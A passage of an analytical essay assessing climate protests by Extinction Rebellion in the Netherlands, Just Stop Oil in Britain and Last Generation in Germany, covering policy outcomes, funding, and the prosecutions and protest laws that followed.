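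### The A12 blockades

The Dutch chapter did the opposite. On 9 September 2023 it began blocking the A12, a main road into The Hague, and promised to return every day until the government ended fossil fuel subsidies. Most of these subsidies are tax breaks, such as exemptions from fuel duty and lower energy tax rates for heavy users. The activists sat close to both parliament and the climate ministry, so the location linked the disruption to the people who could meet their demand.

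The police used water cannon and removed the protesters, many of whom came back. The fund reports more than 9,000 arrests over 27 days. That is almost eight times the number in London in April 2019, but some protesters will have been arrested several times.

On 5 October the Dutch MPs Suzanne Kröger and Raoul Boucke proposed a motion on phasing out fossil fuel subsidies, *Motie van de leden Kröger en Boucke* (2023). Extinction Rebellion suspended its blockades the next day. A revised version of the motion passed on 10 October after the Christian Democrats (CDA) decided to support it. Extinction Rebellion announced that "civil disobedience works," according to NL Times' *MP majority in favor of potential phase-out of fossil fuel subsidies* (2023).

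In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Kröger c.s* (2023), Kröger, Boucke and Christine Teunissen asked Dutch ministers to draw up scenarios for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies over two, five and seven years, and to send them to parliament before Christmas. They also asked how the government could limit the harm to vulnerable groups and businesses. The motion did not require ministers to choose a scenario or abolish any tax break. The Climate Emergency Fund describes a much bigger concession, writing that the government "finally capitulated" and that parliament "ordered a plan for phasing out fossil fuel subsidies".

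The government itself had not given way. MPs passed the motion six weeks before a general election, so a new parliament would receive the scenarios. Rob Jetten, then climate minister, had already warned that not all the tax breaks could end within seven years, according to DutchNews' *CDA backs fossil tax break halt, majority of MPs now in favour* (2023). Two days after the vote, one of the Christian Democrats who had supported it co-signed *Motie van de leden Erkens en Boswijk* (2023), which warned that a phase-out could drive production abroad and put Dutch companies at a disadvantage.

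Parliament had also been working on the issue. According to *Initiatiefwet fossiele subsidies afschaffen* (2024), a bill from the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, the government promised in 2016 to end fossil subsidies by 2025, and in 2020 it published an estimate of €4.5 billion a year. In December 2022 MPs asked for a full count, after estimates had ranged from €4.2 billion to €17.5 billion (*Gewijzigde motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, 2022). In May 2023 the MP Pieter Grinwis proposed a motion calling for a path to phasing out harmful tax breaks (*Motie van het lid Grinwis*, 2023). The full count, published with the budget in September 2023, came to between €39.7 billion and €46.4 billion.

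The protests probably influenced some of those steps. Extinction Rebellion had blocked the same road in November 2022, a month before MPs asked for the full count. The 2023 blockades kept the issue in the news as the government published a figure roughly ten times its earlier one. Those blockades probably explain why MPs voted in October and why the Christian Democrats felt they had to take a position, but they do not explain why the Netherlands was examining its subsidies in the first place.

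### What happened to the Dutch subsidies

The subsidies were still worth €29.8 billion in 2025 by the official count. The Dutch government's *Fossiele voordelen* (2025), an appendix to the 2026 budget, reports that this was €1.3 billion more than the year before, mainly because people and companies used more gas, fuel oil and kerosene.

The 2025 total is at least €9.9 billion below the one that MPs cited in 2023, but the difference probably doesn't reflect a cut of that size, because officials now use a method that two government research institutes published in October 2023, after the earlier count. The total is also a poor estimate of what abolition would raise, since companies facing a higher tax would use less fuel or move.

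A second measure in the appendix compares what polluters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide with an estimated climate cost of €174. By this measure, the shortfall for fossil fuel use was €18 billion in 2024. The wider shortfall for all greenhouse gases grew that year, partly because the price of European emission permits fell from about €85 to €67 a tonne. Either measure can therefore rise or fall without any change in Dutch policy, and individual tax breaks are a better guide to what the government has done.

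Some of those tax breaks have become less generous. Greenhouse growers are gradually losing part of their exemption from gas tax, their reduced rate is rising, and since 2025 they have paid a separate carbon levy. Other decisions have favoured fossil fuels. The coalition agreement of January 2026 set aside €900 million to keep a lower petrol duty until 2027, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Fiscaal* (2026). Metro's *Kabinet trekt ruim 950 miljoen euro uit voor energiemaatregelen* (2026) reports that when energy prices rose in spring 2026, the cabinet rejected temporary cuts in energy tax and fuel duty and instead chose measures such as lower road tax for lorries and business vans.

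In late 2025 the climate ministry (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei) published a phase-out plan, *Uitfaseerplan fossiele brandstofsubsidies*. It puts European and international action first and turns to national measures where that fails, partly because treaties and EU rules prevent the Netherlands from taxing fuel for international flights or inland shipping on its own. In a motion from the last week of the blockades, *Motie van de leden Van Weyenberg en Grinwis* (2023), two MPs stated that European rules stood in the way of abolishing half the subsidies. The Dutch government alone could therefore meet only part of the protesters' demand.

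The blockades may have had their most lasting effect on international cooperation. In the same motion, the two MPs called for a European coalition on the issue, and Jetten was publicly making a similar case. By December 2023 the Netherlands had founded an alliance, now with 17 members, of countries that publish their fossil fuel subsidies and plan to end them. The 2025 plan fulfils a commitment to that alliance. The protests may have given Jetten a reason to move faster, though he favoured a phase-out anyway.

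Jetten, whose party co-sponsored the 2023 motion, has since become prime minister and leads a minority cabinet that includes the Christian Democrats. The cabinet now wants to abolish the carbon levy on industry to make Dutch companies more competitive, according to Joop's *Hypocriet kabinet vangt geld voor klimaatbeleid uit Brussel*, an opinion article that draws on reporting by the investigative outlet Follow the Money.

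## Just Stop Oil and the North Sea licensing decision

Just Stop Oil began with a demand narrow enough for a government to grant. On 14 February 2022 it told British ministers to end all new licences and consents for fossil fuel projects, according to its July 2024 statement, *Paint the town orange!* Extinction Rebellion, by contrast, had wanted the whole economy to reach net zero within a few years. In *Just Stop Oil Has Declared Victory. What Now?*, Hames (2024) recalls an activist telling him in early 2022 that the new group wanted a quick win for the environmental movement. The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped* describes Just Stop Oil as a youth-led offshoot of Extinction Rebellion and other climate groups, though the two supporters quoted in the July 2024 statement were 68 and 69.

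The difference between a licence and a consent matters for judging what the group achieved. A company needs a licence from the offshore regulator, the North Sea Transition Authority, to explore for or extract oil and gas in an area. To bring a new field into production, it also needs consent for that development. Decades can pass between the two, so a government can stop issuing licences and still allow new fields to open.

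### From oil terminals to paintings and sport

In April and August 2022, supporters blockaded oil terminals around the country. The group says many petrol stations ran out of fuel as a result. The soup protest followed that October and the snooker protest in April 2023. Supporters later held slow marches through London, sprayed paint on planes at Stansted airport and disrupted a West End performance of *The Tempest*. The Climate Emergency Fund counts hundreds of actions and over 3,000 arrests between 2022 and 2024.

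The organisers changed targets because the terminal blockades had attracted too little attention, as their spokesperson Mel Carrington complained. The blockades did get some coverage. For example, the fund's *Case Statement* links to a Guardian report on those of August 2022. But a blockade probably stops being news after a day or two, and a series of stunts gives reporters something new to cover each time.

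By moving to galleries and sports events, Just Stop Oil gave up most of its power to hurt the industry and came to depend almost entirely on attention. A terminal blockade interrupts an oil company's deliveries, but throwing soup on a painting does the company no direct harm. Slow marches had the different advantage of being, as Carrington told Woody, "something that anyone can get involved in".

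Just Stop Oil became famous. It says that 92% of people in Britain recognised its name by November 2022 and that mentions of it rose by 400% that year, though a large rise is unsurprising for a new group that starts with almost no mentions. The group also reports that press mentions of "new oil and gas" rose by 23% in 2023, which is closer to what it wanted. But some of those mentions came from a dispute between the main political parties, and a count of mentions can't show how much of the rise was due to the protesters rather than the politicians.

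### Who paid for the group

Just Stop Oil spent about £5 million ($6.3 million) between its first protests in April 2022 and the July 2024 general election. The figure comes from the Climate Emergency Fund, which says it provided over $1 million in seed funding.

The $1 million in seed funding equals about 16% of the group's spending, which is hard to reconcile with the fund's role as majority funder. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports what shares of the group's first two annual budgets came from the fund. If the group's income was close to its spending, those shares add up to well over $2 million. The most likely explanation is that the $1 million covers only the earliest grants.

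In its May 2023 statement *Labour supports no new oil and gas*, Just Stop Oil called the fund its primary funder for "recruitment, training, and capacity building". That wording suggests that other donors paid for at least some of the group's other costs.

The best-known of those donors was Dale Vince, founder of the green energy supplier Ecotricity. He supported the group from the start and gave it more than £340,000, about 7% of what it spent up to the election. He stopped giving nine months before the election.

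### Dale Vince's withdrawal

Vince announced on 6 October 2023 that he would stop funding Just Stop Oil. He had joined one of its protests in June, and Channel 4 News' *Green entrepreneur Dale Vince announces he’ll stop funding Just Stop Oil* reports that he was still praising its tactics in July.

Vince still supported disruption in principle. His Guardian article explaining the decision, *I helped fund Just Stop Oil, but no more* (2023), repeated his support for the group's demand and said "the more disruption, the more effective the protest". The BBC's *Dale Vince* reports his argument that the Conservative government had shown it would drill "come what may", so further protest was "pointless" and would only help the party's "culture-war narrative". He concluded that people who wanted to stop oil first had to "just stop the Tories".

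Vince was already one of Labour's major donors when news reports gave the impression that he was switching his money from protest to the party. Full Fact's *Labour has received around £1.5 million from a Just Stop Oil donor* (2023) found that he had given Labour that sum through his company by June 2023, over four times what he gave Just Stop Oil in total. His new project was Just Vote, a campaign to get young people and first-time voters to the polls.

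Vince wanted Labour to win, but by also funding Just Stop Oil he had created a problem for the party. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, claimed in early 2023 that Just Stop Oil helped to "bankroll" Labour and its leader, Keir Starmer. Full Fact found no evidence that the group had given the party anything, but Vince's gifts to both made the accusation easy to repeat.

Labour won nine months after he withdrew, but it was already far ahead in the polls, so its win does not show that his money was better spent on voters.

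### How the policy developed

The 2022 dates in this table come from Just Stop Oil. The May 2023 date comes from Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, and Full Fact's *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2025) covers Labour's pledge from the manifesto to October 2026. The November 2026 date comes from UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), and the December date comes from Ayes and Noes' *Energy Independence Bill be read a second time* (2026).

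| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2022 | Just Stop Oil issues its demand |
| April and August 2022 | Supporters blockade oil terminals |
| By 25 September 2022 | The Financial Times reports that Starmer has pledged to end new oil and gas |
| 24 October 2022 | Starmer repeats the pledge to a Just Stop Oil supporter on LBC radio |
| 28 May 2023 | The Sunday Times reports Labour's plan to stop new licences |
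| 24 May 2024 | The regulator issues its most recent licence |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the election with a manifesto promising no licences "to explore new fields" |
| August 2024 | The government announces a consultation and the regulator pauses licensing |
| 26 November 2025 | The North Sea Future Plan confirms the policy |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech promises to put it into law |
| October 2026 | The government approves production at the Jackdaw gas field |
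| 4 November 2026 | Ministers introduce the Energy Independence Bill |
| 3 December 2026 | The Commons votes on the bill's second reading |

Labour has kept its promise so far. The 2025 plan went slightly further than the manifesto's wording by ruling out new production licences as well as exploration licences. But at the start of December 2026 the regulator still had the legal power to grant licences, and the policy depended on the regulator not using it. Part 9 of the bill would remove that power, according to *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith.

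A later government could restore licensing. Repealing the ban would take a parliamentary majority, according to NS Energy's *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences*, and City AM's *King’s Speech* reports that both the Conservatives and Reform UK have vowed to overturn it. Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, also opposes the ban, according to Holyrood's *John Swinnney opposes UK Government move to ban new oil and gas* (2026). In May 2023, Just Stop Oil listed the Scottish government among those that already supported "no new oil".

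The ban has two gaps, one much larger than the other. The smaller is a new "transitional energy certificate", which will let companies drill next to already licensed fields, as long as they do no exploration. The government expects these certificates to yield about 60 million barrels. In The Independent's *UK Government to allow oil and gas extraction near existing North Sea*, the founder of the research group Carbon Tracker put the amount at 45 million, less than three weeks of British energy use.

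The larger gap is the oil and gas that companies already have licences for. According to UA.News' *UK Parliament receives bill to ban new North Sea licenses*, the regulator told MPs that areas already licensed hold most of the oil and gas it still expects the North Sea to produce. Rosebank, an oil field west of Shetland, contains an estimated 300 to 500 million barrels, at least five times as much as the government expects from all the certificates. By early December, ministers had not decided whether to approve Rosebank, and they may not decide until 2027. They approved Jackdaw on the grounds that it already had a licence.

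Just Stop Oil's original demand covered consents as well as licences, so the government has met only part of it. The group went further in 2023, when it said Labour's pledge would be "meaningless" unless the party revoked any licences granted before the election. Labour has instead promised to keep existing fields open for their full lifetime.

### Did the protests win the policy?

The Climate Emergency Fund calls the licensing policy a "direct result" of Just Stop Oil's organising, although it assumes the group deserves 10% of the credit when it calculates the impact. The fund dates Labour's commitment to May 2023, after activists had thrown soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and orange powder over a snooker table. Just Stop Oil dates it eight months earlier, before both protests.

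If the group's date is right, its most famous protests cannot have caused the original pledge, which Starmer made about three weeks before the soup protest and almost seven months before the snooker one. The only earlier protests the group mentions are the terminal blockades, which Carrington considered a failure with the press. Any influence the group had on the original pledge would therefore be poor evidence that the later stunts worked.

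Those stunts could still have made it harder for Labour to drop its promise. Hundreds of protests about new licences kept the question in the news, and the party would have had to explain a reversal. But Labour did not need continued pressure from Just Stop Oil, which ended its protests in April 2025. The government published its plan that November and introduced the bill a year later, after Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister.

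Labour also had electoral reasons to adopt the policy. By May 2023, according to Just Stop Oil, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish and Welsh governments all supported ending new oil and gas. A cross-party committee of MPs wanted the government to set an end date. Just Stop Oil presented this list as proof of its success, but it equally suggests that Labour was catching up with parties competing for the same voters. In its manifesto, Labour argued that new licences would not cut bills or make the country energy secure, and would harm the climate.

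Other campaigners had been working on the issue for longer than Just Stop Oil. *How We Won, How We Build On It*, by Harris, Hampton and colleagues, traces the policy to a 2019 report by three environmental groups on the climate impact of North Sea extraction. It credits the Stop Cambo and Stop Rosebank campaigns, which fought two oil fields, as well as legal challenges and research with oil workers. It mentions Just Stop Oil once, as one of several groups that rose in 2019, although Just Stop Oil did not exist until 2022. Some of the writers work for organisations that ran these campaigns, so they are hardly neutral, but their account shows that a large movement was pursuing the same goal by other means. LSE also reported that hundreds of academics had urged Sunak in a letter to stop approving new fields.

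In the Finch ruling, judges required new oil and gas projects to count the emissions from burning what they produce. A Scottish court then overturned the approvals for Rosebank and Jackdaw. These rulings delayed individual fields whose owners already had licences, so they do little to explain why Labour promised to stop issuing new ones.

Two major trade unions, the GMB and Unite, criticised the pledge within days of the Sunday Times report. Labour could not easily ignore them, because unions had supplied just over £5 million of the £5.4 million in donations that the party registered during the 2019 election campaign. Labour's leaders must have had strong reasons to keep the policy, though union opposition may help explain why they protected existing fields.

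Energy prices seem to have affected decisions about individual fields more than they affected the ban. In spring 2026 a war in Iran nearly doubled the price of crude oil within a month, but ministers still announced the legislation. That autumn they allowed Jackdaw to open. In The Standard's *UK govt approves drilling in Jackdaw gas field*, Burnham says that the field would help keep homes warm that winter and calls his approach "pragmatic". A field that is ready to produce can ease an energy shortage sooner than a new exploration licence can, because exploration usually takes years.

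Labour's leaders were openly hostile to Just Stop Oil. In 2023 the group complained that the party was calling for protesters to be "criminalised" and pushing for injunctions against them. *Just Stop Oil calls it quits* (Mathiesen, 2025) reports that Labour ministers later joined the Conservatives in calling its members "zealots". This hostility makes a direct bargain between the party and the group very unlikely, but it does not rule out influence, because a politician who fears looking weak would deny giving way to protesters even if they had changed his mind.

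Labour's opponents also used the group's reputation against the party. Critics called the policy a "Just Stop Oil plan", a label that Carbon Brief, a climate news site, rejected. Right-wing newspapers published at least ten editorials against the pledge in the days after the report, and the Sun alone ran seven in a row. Two months later Sunak promised to "max out" North Sea production. Just Stop Oil counted the resulting front pages as a success because they drew more attention to the issue, but the government had moved further from the group's demand.

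The protests probably did more to make licensing a prominent national issue than to decide which side Labour took. Labour had several other reasons to make the pledge, and kept it after the protests ended. The protests could still have influenced Labour's position as it took shape in 2022, but the public record gives no good way to measure that influence.

### Why the group stopped

On 27 March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced it would end direct action after a final protest in Parliament Square on 26 April. In the statement, published by Heart (2025), the group said its first demand was now government policy and called itself "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history". It also claimed to have kept over 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground and said the courts had ruled new licences unlawful.

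The first claim is partly true. The claim about the courts is wrong, because judges had overturned approvals for particular fields and had not ruled against licensing in general. The number of barrels depends on oil that companies might have found and extracted under licences not yet issued. On the day of the announcement, a government spokesman said that oil and gas had a future "for decades to come", according to HASTA's *Just Stop Oil Call It Quits on Chaos*.

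Victory alone does not explain why Just Stop Oil closed when it did, because the group had already declared victory in July 2024, when four supporters poured orange powder paint across the roads into Parliament Square. It then adopted a far more ambitious demand, a binding international treaty to end the extraction and burning of fossil fuels by 2030, and continued protesting for another eight months. No British government could meet that demand alone, so it offered no prospect of a quick win. The group had also promised in 2023 not to stop until "no new oil, gas and coal is enshrined in law", which had not happened when it closed.

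Meanwhile, the legal risk of taking part had become much greater. Courts had given many of the group's activists long prison terms, as Cyprus Mail's *Climate protest group Just Stop Oil says it will halt direct action* (2025) noted, and two of those jailed had thrown soup at *Sunflowers*. Prison removes experienced organisers and makes it harder to persuade new volunteers to risk arrest. Because the group's method depended on people accepting arrest, the prison terms probably mattered at least as much as the change in government policy.

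A fall in recruitment would fit this explanation, but the evidence that recruitment fell is indirect. In its last months the group poured latex over a robot in a Tesla shop and painted Charles Darwin's grave, which took far fewer people than blockading several oil terminals. But it had been moving towards small stunts since 2022, so their size is weak evidence that the group was losing volunteers.

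Just Stop Oil said that "we need a different approach" because corporations and billionaires were corrupting politics around the world. Youth Demand, a related group that campaigns on climate and Gaza, continued to protest. It had started before Just Stop Oil closed, so it is not strictly a successor. Many former Just Stop Oil supporters still faced trials, electronic tags and surveillance.

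## Prosecutions and new protest laws in Britain and Germany

Just Stop Oil's supporters ran much greater legal risks than Extinction Rebellion's had in 2019, partly because Parliament had rewritten the offence of public nuisance. The offence covers conduct that endangers the public or obstructs people in using a public right, such as the right to travel along a road. Judges had defined it through their rulings for centuries, until the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 replaced it with a statutory offence that carries up to ten years in prison. The new offence took effect in England and Wales on 28 June 2022, between Just Stop Oil's first two waves of blockades at oil terminals.

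In some ways the new offence is narrower. It has a maximum sentence of ten years, where the old one had no fixed maximum, and prosecutors must now prove that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, though the obstruction itself need not be serious. But judges have treated the ten-year maximum as a reason for long sentences. In 2023 two Just Stop Oil supporters, Morgan Trowland and Marcus Decker, appealed against terms of three years and two years seven months for climbing a bridge on the M25, the motorway around London. The appeal judges called the terms severe but upheld them. They said the new maximum expressed Parliament's "clear intention that stringent custodial sentences may be required" for protest of this kind. The Court of Appeal repeated this passage in *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R* (2025).

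Parliament went further in the Public Order Act 2023. It created offences of locking on (attaching oneself to a person, object or building to cause serious disruption), tunnelling, obstructing major transport works and interfering with key national infrastructure. The Act also gave police wider powers to stop and search people for protest equipment, and let courts impose "serious disruption prevention orders", which the government's summary, *The Public Order Bill*, describes as aimed at people determined to disrupt the public repeatedly.

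The *Public Order Act 2023* sets maximum prison terms of three years for tunnelling, 12 months for interfering with infrastructure and six months for locking on, all far below the ten-year maximum for public nuisance. Just Stop Oil's longest prison terms were for public nuisance, over protests that took place before the Act existed.

A company or public body can also ask a civil court for an injunction banning people from blocking a particular road or terminal. The injunction can bind people whose names the claimant does not know. Breaching it is contempt of court, and a judge can impose up to two years in prison without a jury trial. In November 2021 the High Court jailed nine Insulate Britain supporters for breaching an injunction that covered the M25.

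### How far climate protest caused the new laws

Ministers presented the 2023 Act as protection for the public and businesses. In their factsheet, *Public Order Bill*, they supported peaceful protest in principle but cited "serious disruption caused by a small minority of protestors". Official notes on the *Public Order Act 2023* mention delays to travellers, costly delays to construction and interruptions to supplies of goods such as fuel.

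The choice of offences points to environmental protesters more clearly. The government's list of key infrastructure includes oil and gas sites, which Just Stop Oil had blockaded, and printing presses, which Extinction Rebellion had blockaded in 2020. Opponents of the HS2 railway had dug tunnels in London, and Just Stop Oil supporters occupied tunnels under the roads to an Essex oil terminal in August 2022. In the Trowland appeal, judges also said that Parliament introduced the 2022 public nuisance offence amid increasing protest by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain.

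But the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended a statutory offence in 2015, before either group existed. Climate protest therefore explains the timing of the offence better than its content.

The 2023 Act is more closely linked to disruptive climate protest. Ministers first proposed several of its offences in late 2021, after Insulate Britain's motorway blockades, and the House of Lords rejected them. The government brought them back in May 2022, weeks after the first blockades of oil terminals. It also had political reasons for wanting to look tough, but few other movements were using these tactics at the time. The powers now apply to every protest group in England and Wales.

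### The M25 conspiracy case

On 2 November 2022 Just Stop Oil held a Zoom call for people who might help to disrupt the M25. Daniel Shaw chaired it, and the main speaker was Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Hallam said that climbers could occupy the gantries, the metal frames over the road, at regular intervals all the way around the motorway, and that traffic would then fill it and back up onto feeder roads. He predicted "a hundred times more disruption" than two or three people could cause. Louise Lancaster, Lucia Whittaker de Abreu and Cressida Gethin described their own earlier protests to encourage volunteers.

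From 7 to 10 November, 45 people climbed gantries or tried to, and the police closed large sections of the motorway each day. Prosecutors charged the five speakers with conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so the prosecution did not have to show that any of the five had personally stopped traffic.

The call was central to the case because it recorded the plan and each speaker's part in promoting it. Other evidence showed that Shaw had helped recruit and train climbers, and that Lancaster had rented accommodation for them and bought equipment. Whittaker de Abreu and Gethin were dressed and equipped to climb when police arrested them. After a four-week trial, a jury convicted all five on 11 July 2024, and Judge Christopher Hehir sentenced them a week later.

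| Defendant | Part in the plan | Sentence, July 2024 | After appeal, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Hallam | Devised the disruption and led the call | 5 years | 4 years |
| Daniel Shaw | Chaired the call, recruited and trained climbers | 4 years | 3 years |
| Louise Lancaster | Spoke on the call, rented accommodation, bought equipment | 4 years | 3 years |
| Lucia Whittaker de Abreu | Spoke on the call, prepared to climb | 4 years | 2 years 6 months |
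| Cressida Gethin | Spoke on the call, prepared to climb | 4 years | 2 years 6 months |

Hehir had detailed figures on the harm. The protest affected 708,523 vehicles and caused 50,856 hours of delay, at an estimated economic cost of £769,966. The Metropolitan Police alone spent over £1 million, and five other forces were also involved. The delay averaged a little over four minutes per vehicle, but it fell very unevenly, and some people missed funerals.

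English law also required Hehir to consider the harm the defendants intended. They had hoped for gridlock across southern England, which he thought would have endangered food supplies and public order. He counted several other facts against them. All five had previous convictions for direct action and were on bail in other cases at the time. They knew of a High Court injunction covering the motorway, because someone had mentioned it on the call. Lancaster was already under a suspended prison sentence for breaching an injunction by climbing an M25 gantry that July.

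The Court of Appeal agreed that the offence was very serious. Hallam had told the others on the call that he wanted "such massive economic disruption that the Government cannot ignore the demand". The judges distinguished between persuading a government and trying to force it, and said the plan was peaceful only in that it was nonviolent.

They nevertheless found all five sentences too long. Hehir had given no weight to the defendants' conscientious motives, which can make an offender less blameworthy even when the protest is disproportionate. When sentencing, he had also failed to consider their rights to free expression and assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges held that trespass weakens those rights considerably but doesn't remove them.

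The court compared Hallam's sentence with Trowland's three years, though it warned against treating that term as a standard rate. Hallam's offence was worse because it lasted four days and was meant to cause far more disruption. But he had never before received an immediate prison sentence for a protest, and the judges wanted to avoid a steady rise in sentences. They cut his term by a year and, to keep the same gap between his sentence and those of Shaw and Lancaster, cut theirs by a year each.

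The other two received larger reductions. Whittaker de Abreu had not reoffended since 2022 and, unlike the other four, had not disrupted the trial. Gethin was 20 when she joined the plan. Hehir had refused to allow for her age because she was intelligent and well educated, but the appeal judges said that intelligence isn't the same as maturity.

The reductions cut the combined terms from 21 years to 15. The same court heard 11 other appeals by Just Stop Oil supporters. It reduced one gantry climber's sentence by two months and rejected the other ten appeals, including those of the two people sentenced to 24 and 20 months for throwing soup at *Sunflowers*.

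Five of the gantry climbers had received between 20 and 24 months, after a 10% reduction for pleading guilty. Without that reduction, the longest of their terms would have been about 27 months, still shorter than the 30 months that Whittaker de Abreu and Gethin received on appeal. The judge in the climbers' case called them "the willing volunteers" and contrasted them with the organisers. Climbers tended to receive shorter sentences than organisers, but Trowland, who only climbed, got three years.

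Conspiracy law matters for protest groups with paid staff because organisers who recruit and train volunteers do the work that the Climate Emergency Fund's grants usually pay for. A training session is lawful, but it can become evidence of a conspiracy if the people running it have agreed on a particular crime. An organiser who stays away from a road protest can still face a longer sentence than the people who take part.

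### British law since the appeal

Campaigners won a narrower victory in May 2025, two months after the M25 ruling. In June 2023 the home secretary had made regulations that let the police restrict marches causing "more than minor" disruption, partly to target Just Stop Oil's slow marches. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, challenged the regulations, and the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that they were unlawful. The offences in the 2023 Act did not depend on those regulations, and Liberty's guide for protesters, *Protest / Public Order Act*, lists all of the offences as in force.

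The Labour government has mostly added to the restrictions it inherited. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed new offences such as concealing one's identity at a protest in an area designated by the police. In July 2025 ministers also used terrorism law to ban Palestine Action, a group that had damaged military aircraft and arms factories. The ban made it a crime to belong to the group or support it. These measures responded mainly to protests about Gaza, and ministers never banned Just Stop Oil. But the Palestine Action ban showed that a British government could outlaw a protest group as well as prosecute its members.

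### Last Generation

German prosecutors have used a law on criminal organisations against Last Generation (Letzte Generation), a climate group that demanded measures such as a motorway speed limit and cheap public transport. The group was most active in 2022 and 2023, when its supporters glued themselves to roads in Berlin. They also threw mashed potato at a Monet behind glass in Potsdam, blocked runways at Berlin's airport and entered an oil refinery at Schwedt to close the valves on a pipeline, according to *Prozess gegen Klimaaktivist:innen*, a report in the German newspaper taz.

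Last Generation belonged to the A22 Network, whose early budget came mostly from the Climate Emergency Fund. The fund's regional totals do not show how much of this money reached Germany, but any direct grants to Last Generation in 2022 came from the $620,000 for groups in Europe outside Britain.

Section 129 of the German criminal code makes it a crime to form, join or support a criminal organisation, with a maximum sentence of five years. It is aimed at organised crime, but investigators have often used it against political groups, partly because it gives the police extensive surveillance powers at an early stage. Few of those investigations reached court, and those that did usually concerned groups suspected of violence. The legal commentator Stolle (2023) explained that an investigation requires only an initial suspicion, and that some judges had found enough evidence for one against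 Last Generation while lawyers still disagreed about whether the group was a criminal organisation.

Prosecutors in Neuruppin, north of Berlin, began considering a section 129 case against Last Generation in December 2022, and police searched homes in several states. In May 2023 the Munich authorities also carried out raids, seized the group's accounts and took control of its website. They posted a notice there calling Last Generation a criminal organisation, then removed it because no court had convicted anyone of the offence. The seizures restricted the group's money and communications years before a court could try the case.

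Berlin's chief prosecutors repeatedly declined to treat the group as a criminal organisation, even though its best-known blockades took place in their city. Prosecutors elsewhere charged 13 people in three cases. Neuruppin prosecutors charged five people in May 2024, and Flensburg prosecutors charged one. Munich prosecutors charged five in March 2025, according to wallstreet-online's *Letzte Generation eine kriminelle Vereinigung?*, and another two a year later.

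### Where the German cases stand

No court had convicted anyone from Last Generation under section 129 by late November 2026, almost four years after the first investigation began.

| Court | Accused | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Potsdam | 5 | Court accepted the charges in January 2026, but has set no trial date |
| Munich | 7 | Court has not formally accepted the charges, but has reserved dates from March 2027 |
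| Flensburg | 1 | Court refused the section 129 charge in March 2026 |

The Potsdam court told the news agency dpa that it had to give priority to defendants in custody, according to Berliner Abendblatt's *Anklage aus 2024*. Munich may therefore hold the first trial even though Potsdam accepted its case earlier. Kühn (2026) reported the provisional Munich dates in *Prozess gegen die Letzte Generation*. The Munich defendants include Carla Hinrichs, the group's former spokesperson.

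The Flensburg judges examined the accusation in most detail. The defendant, a 33-year-old woman, allegedly helped tamper with an oil pipeline and entered three airports. Section 129 applies only if a group exists to commit crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison and seriously endanger public safety. The judges decided these protests did not meet that test, according to SAT.1 Regional's *Kein Prozess gegen Aktivistin wegen krimineller Vereinigung* (2026). They found no proof of real disruption to the airports' operations and said the group had polarised people without damaging the public's sense of security.

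A local court in Munich had taken the opposite view. A defence lawyer told Dolzer, in *Aus welchem Grund wurde die Anklage nicht zugelassen?*, that the court had reasoned that the blockades endangered public safety because angry drivers attacked the activists. The Munich court relied on a federal ruling about racist graffiti, written after mobs had attacked immigrants in the early 1990s. The Flensburg judges rejected the comparison because the graffiti had made members of a minority afraid to live in Germany, whereas the drivers' violence mainly endangered the protesters, who could leave.

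The Flensburg judges sent the woman's case to a lower court on charges of property damage and trespass. Prosecutors could still appeal the ruling when it was announced, and it does not bind the courts in Potsdam or Munich, whose cases involve different people and a wider set of protests. taz's *Urteil des Landgerichts Flensburg* adds that lawmakers have since toughened the law on these kinds of action, so a future group could face more serious charges for the same acts.

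### Prosecuting the act or the organisation

British prosecutors based the M25 case on what each defendant had said and done to bring about four days of disruption. Supporting Just Stop Oil was not itself a crime. Under Germany's section 129, the court considers whether the group as a whole is a criminal organisation, so a conviction in Munich would affect people who had nothing to do with the protests in the indictment. Hinrichs told taz that anyone who had ever donated €5 could then face a case for supporting a criminal organisation.

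So far the British approach has put far more protesters in prison. The M25 organisers were sentenced 20 months after the protest. German courts have treated many of Last Generation's protests as minor crimes. One court fined an activist €1,350 for spraying orange paint over a university building and a sculpture. In March 2026 a court in Aschaffenburg acquitted people who had glued themselves to a road, because the blockade had briefly delayed only a few drivers, who could easily go around it (LG Aschaffenburg, *Nötigung durch sogenannte "Klimakleber"*, 2026). Those protests caused much less disruption than the M25 plan, so the cases don't show how a German court would have treated Hallam.

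The German approach did damage earlier in the legal process than the British one. British defendants are presumed innocent until a jury decides, though a court may hold them in custody before trial. In Germany, Last Generation lost control of its accounts and website on suspicion alone. It dissolved in January 2025, before the Munich prosecutors had charged anyone, and former members started two new groups, Neue Generation and Widerstandskollektiv.

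### The argument over the penalties

Long sentences are easiest to defend for protests like the one on the M25. Drivers did not choose to take part, and some suffered losses that no policy change could repair. Climbers also endangered themselves, motorists and the emergency workers who had to bring them down. Judges can't make an exception for a cause they think is good, since they would then have to show the same leniency to people who blocked a motorway to demand more drilling. Most of the M25 organisers had also carried on after earlier convictions and lighter punishments.

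Critics point to an older British practice, which the senior judge Lord Hoffmann described in a 2006 case. Protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, while police and courts show restraint. Garden Court Chambers' *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam*, a commentary by a barrister, traces how that practice has fared since. The M25 plan was hardly proportionate, so Hallam's case is a poor one for defending the practice. But the public nuisance offence also covers much smaller obstructions, and Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace joined the 2025 appeal to argue that motive should still count. Their lawyers at Landmark Chambers called the result "an important corrective" in *Court reduces manifestly excessive sentences for Just Stop Oil M25 conspirators*.

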